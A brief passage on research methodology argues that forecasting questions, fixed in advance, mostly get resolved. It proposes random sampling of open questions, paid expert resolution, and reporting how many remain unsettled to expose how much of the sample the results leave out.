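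Forecasts avoid part of this problem. Researchers can choose the questions and the date in advance, and nearly all the questions get an answer however events turn out. For other subjects, researchers could draw a random sample of open questions and pay experts to settle as many as possible, however long each one takes. Reporting how many remained unsettled would show how much of the sample the results leave out.
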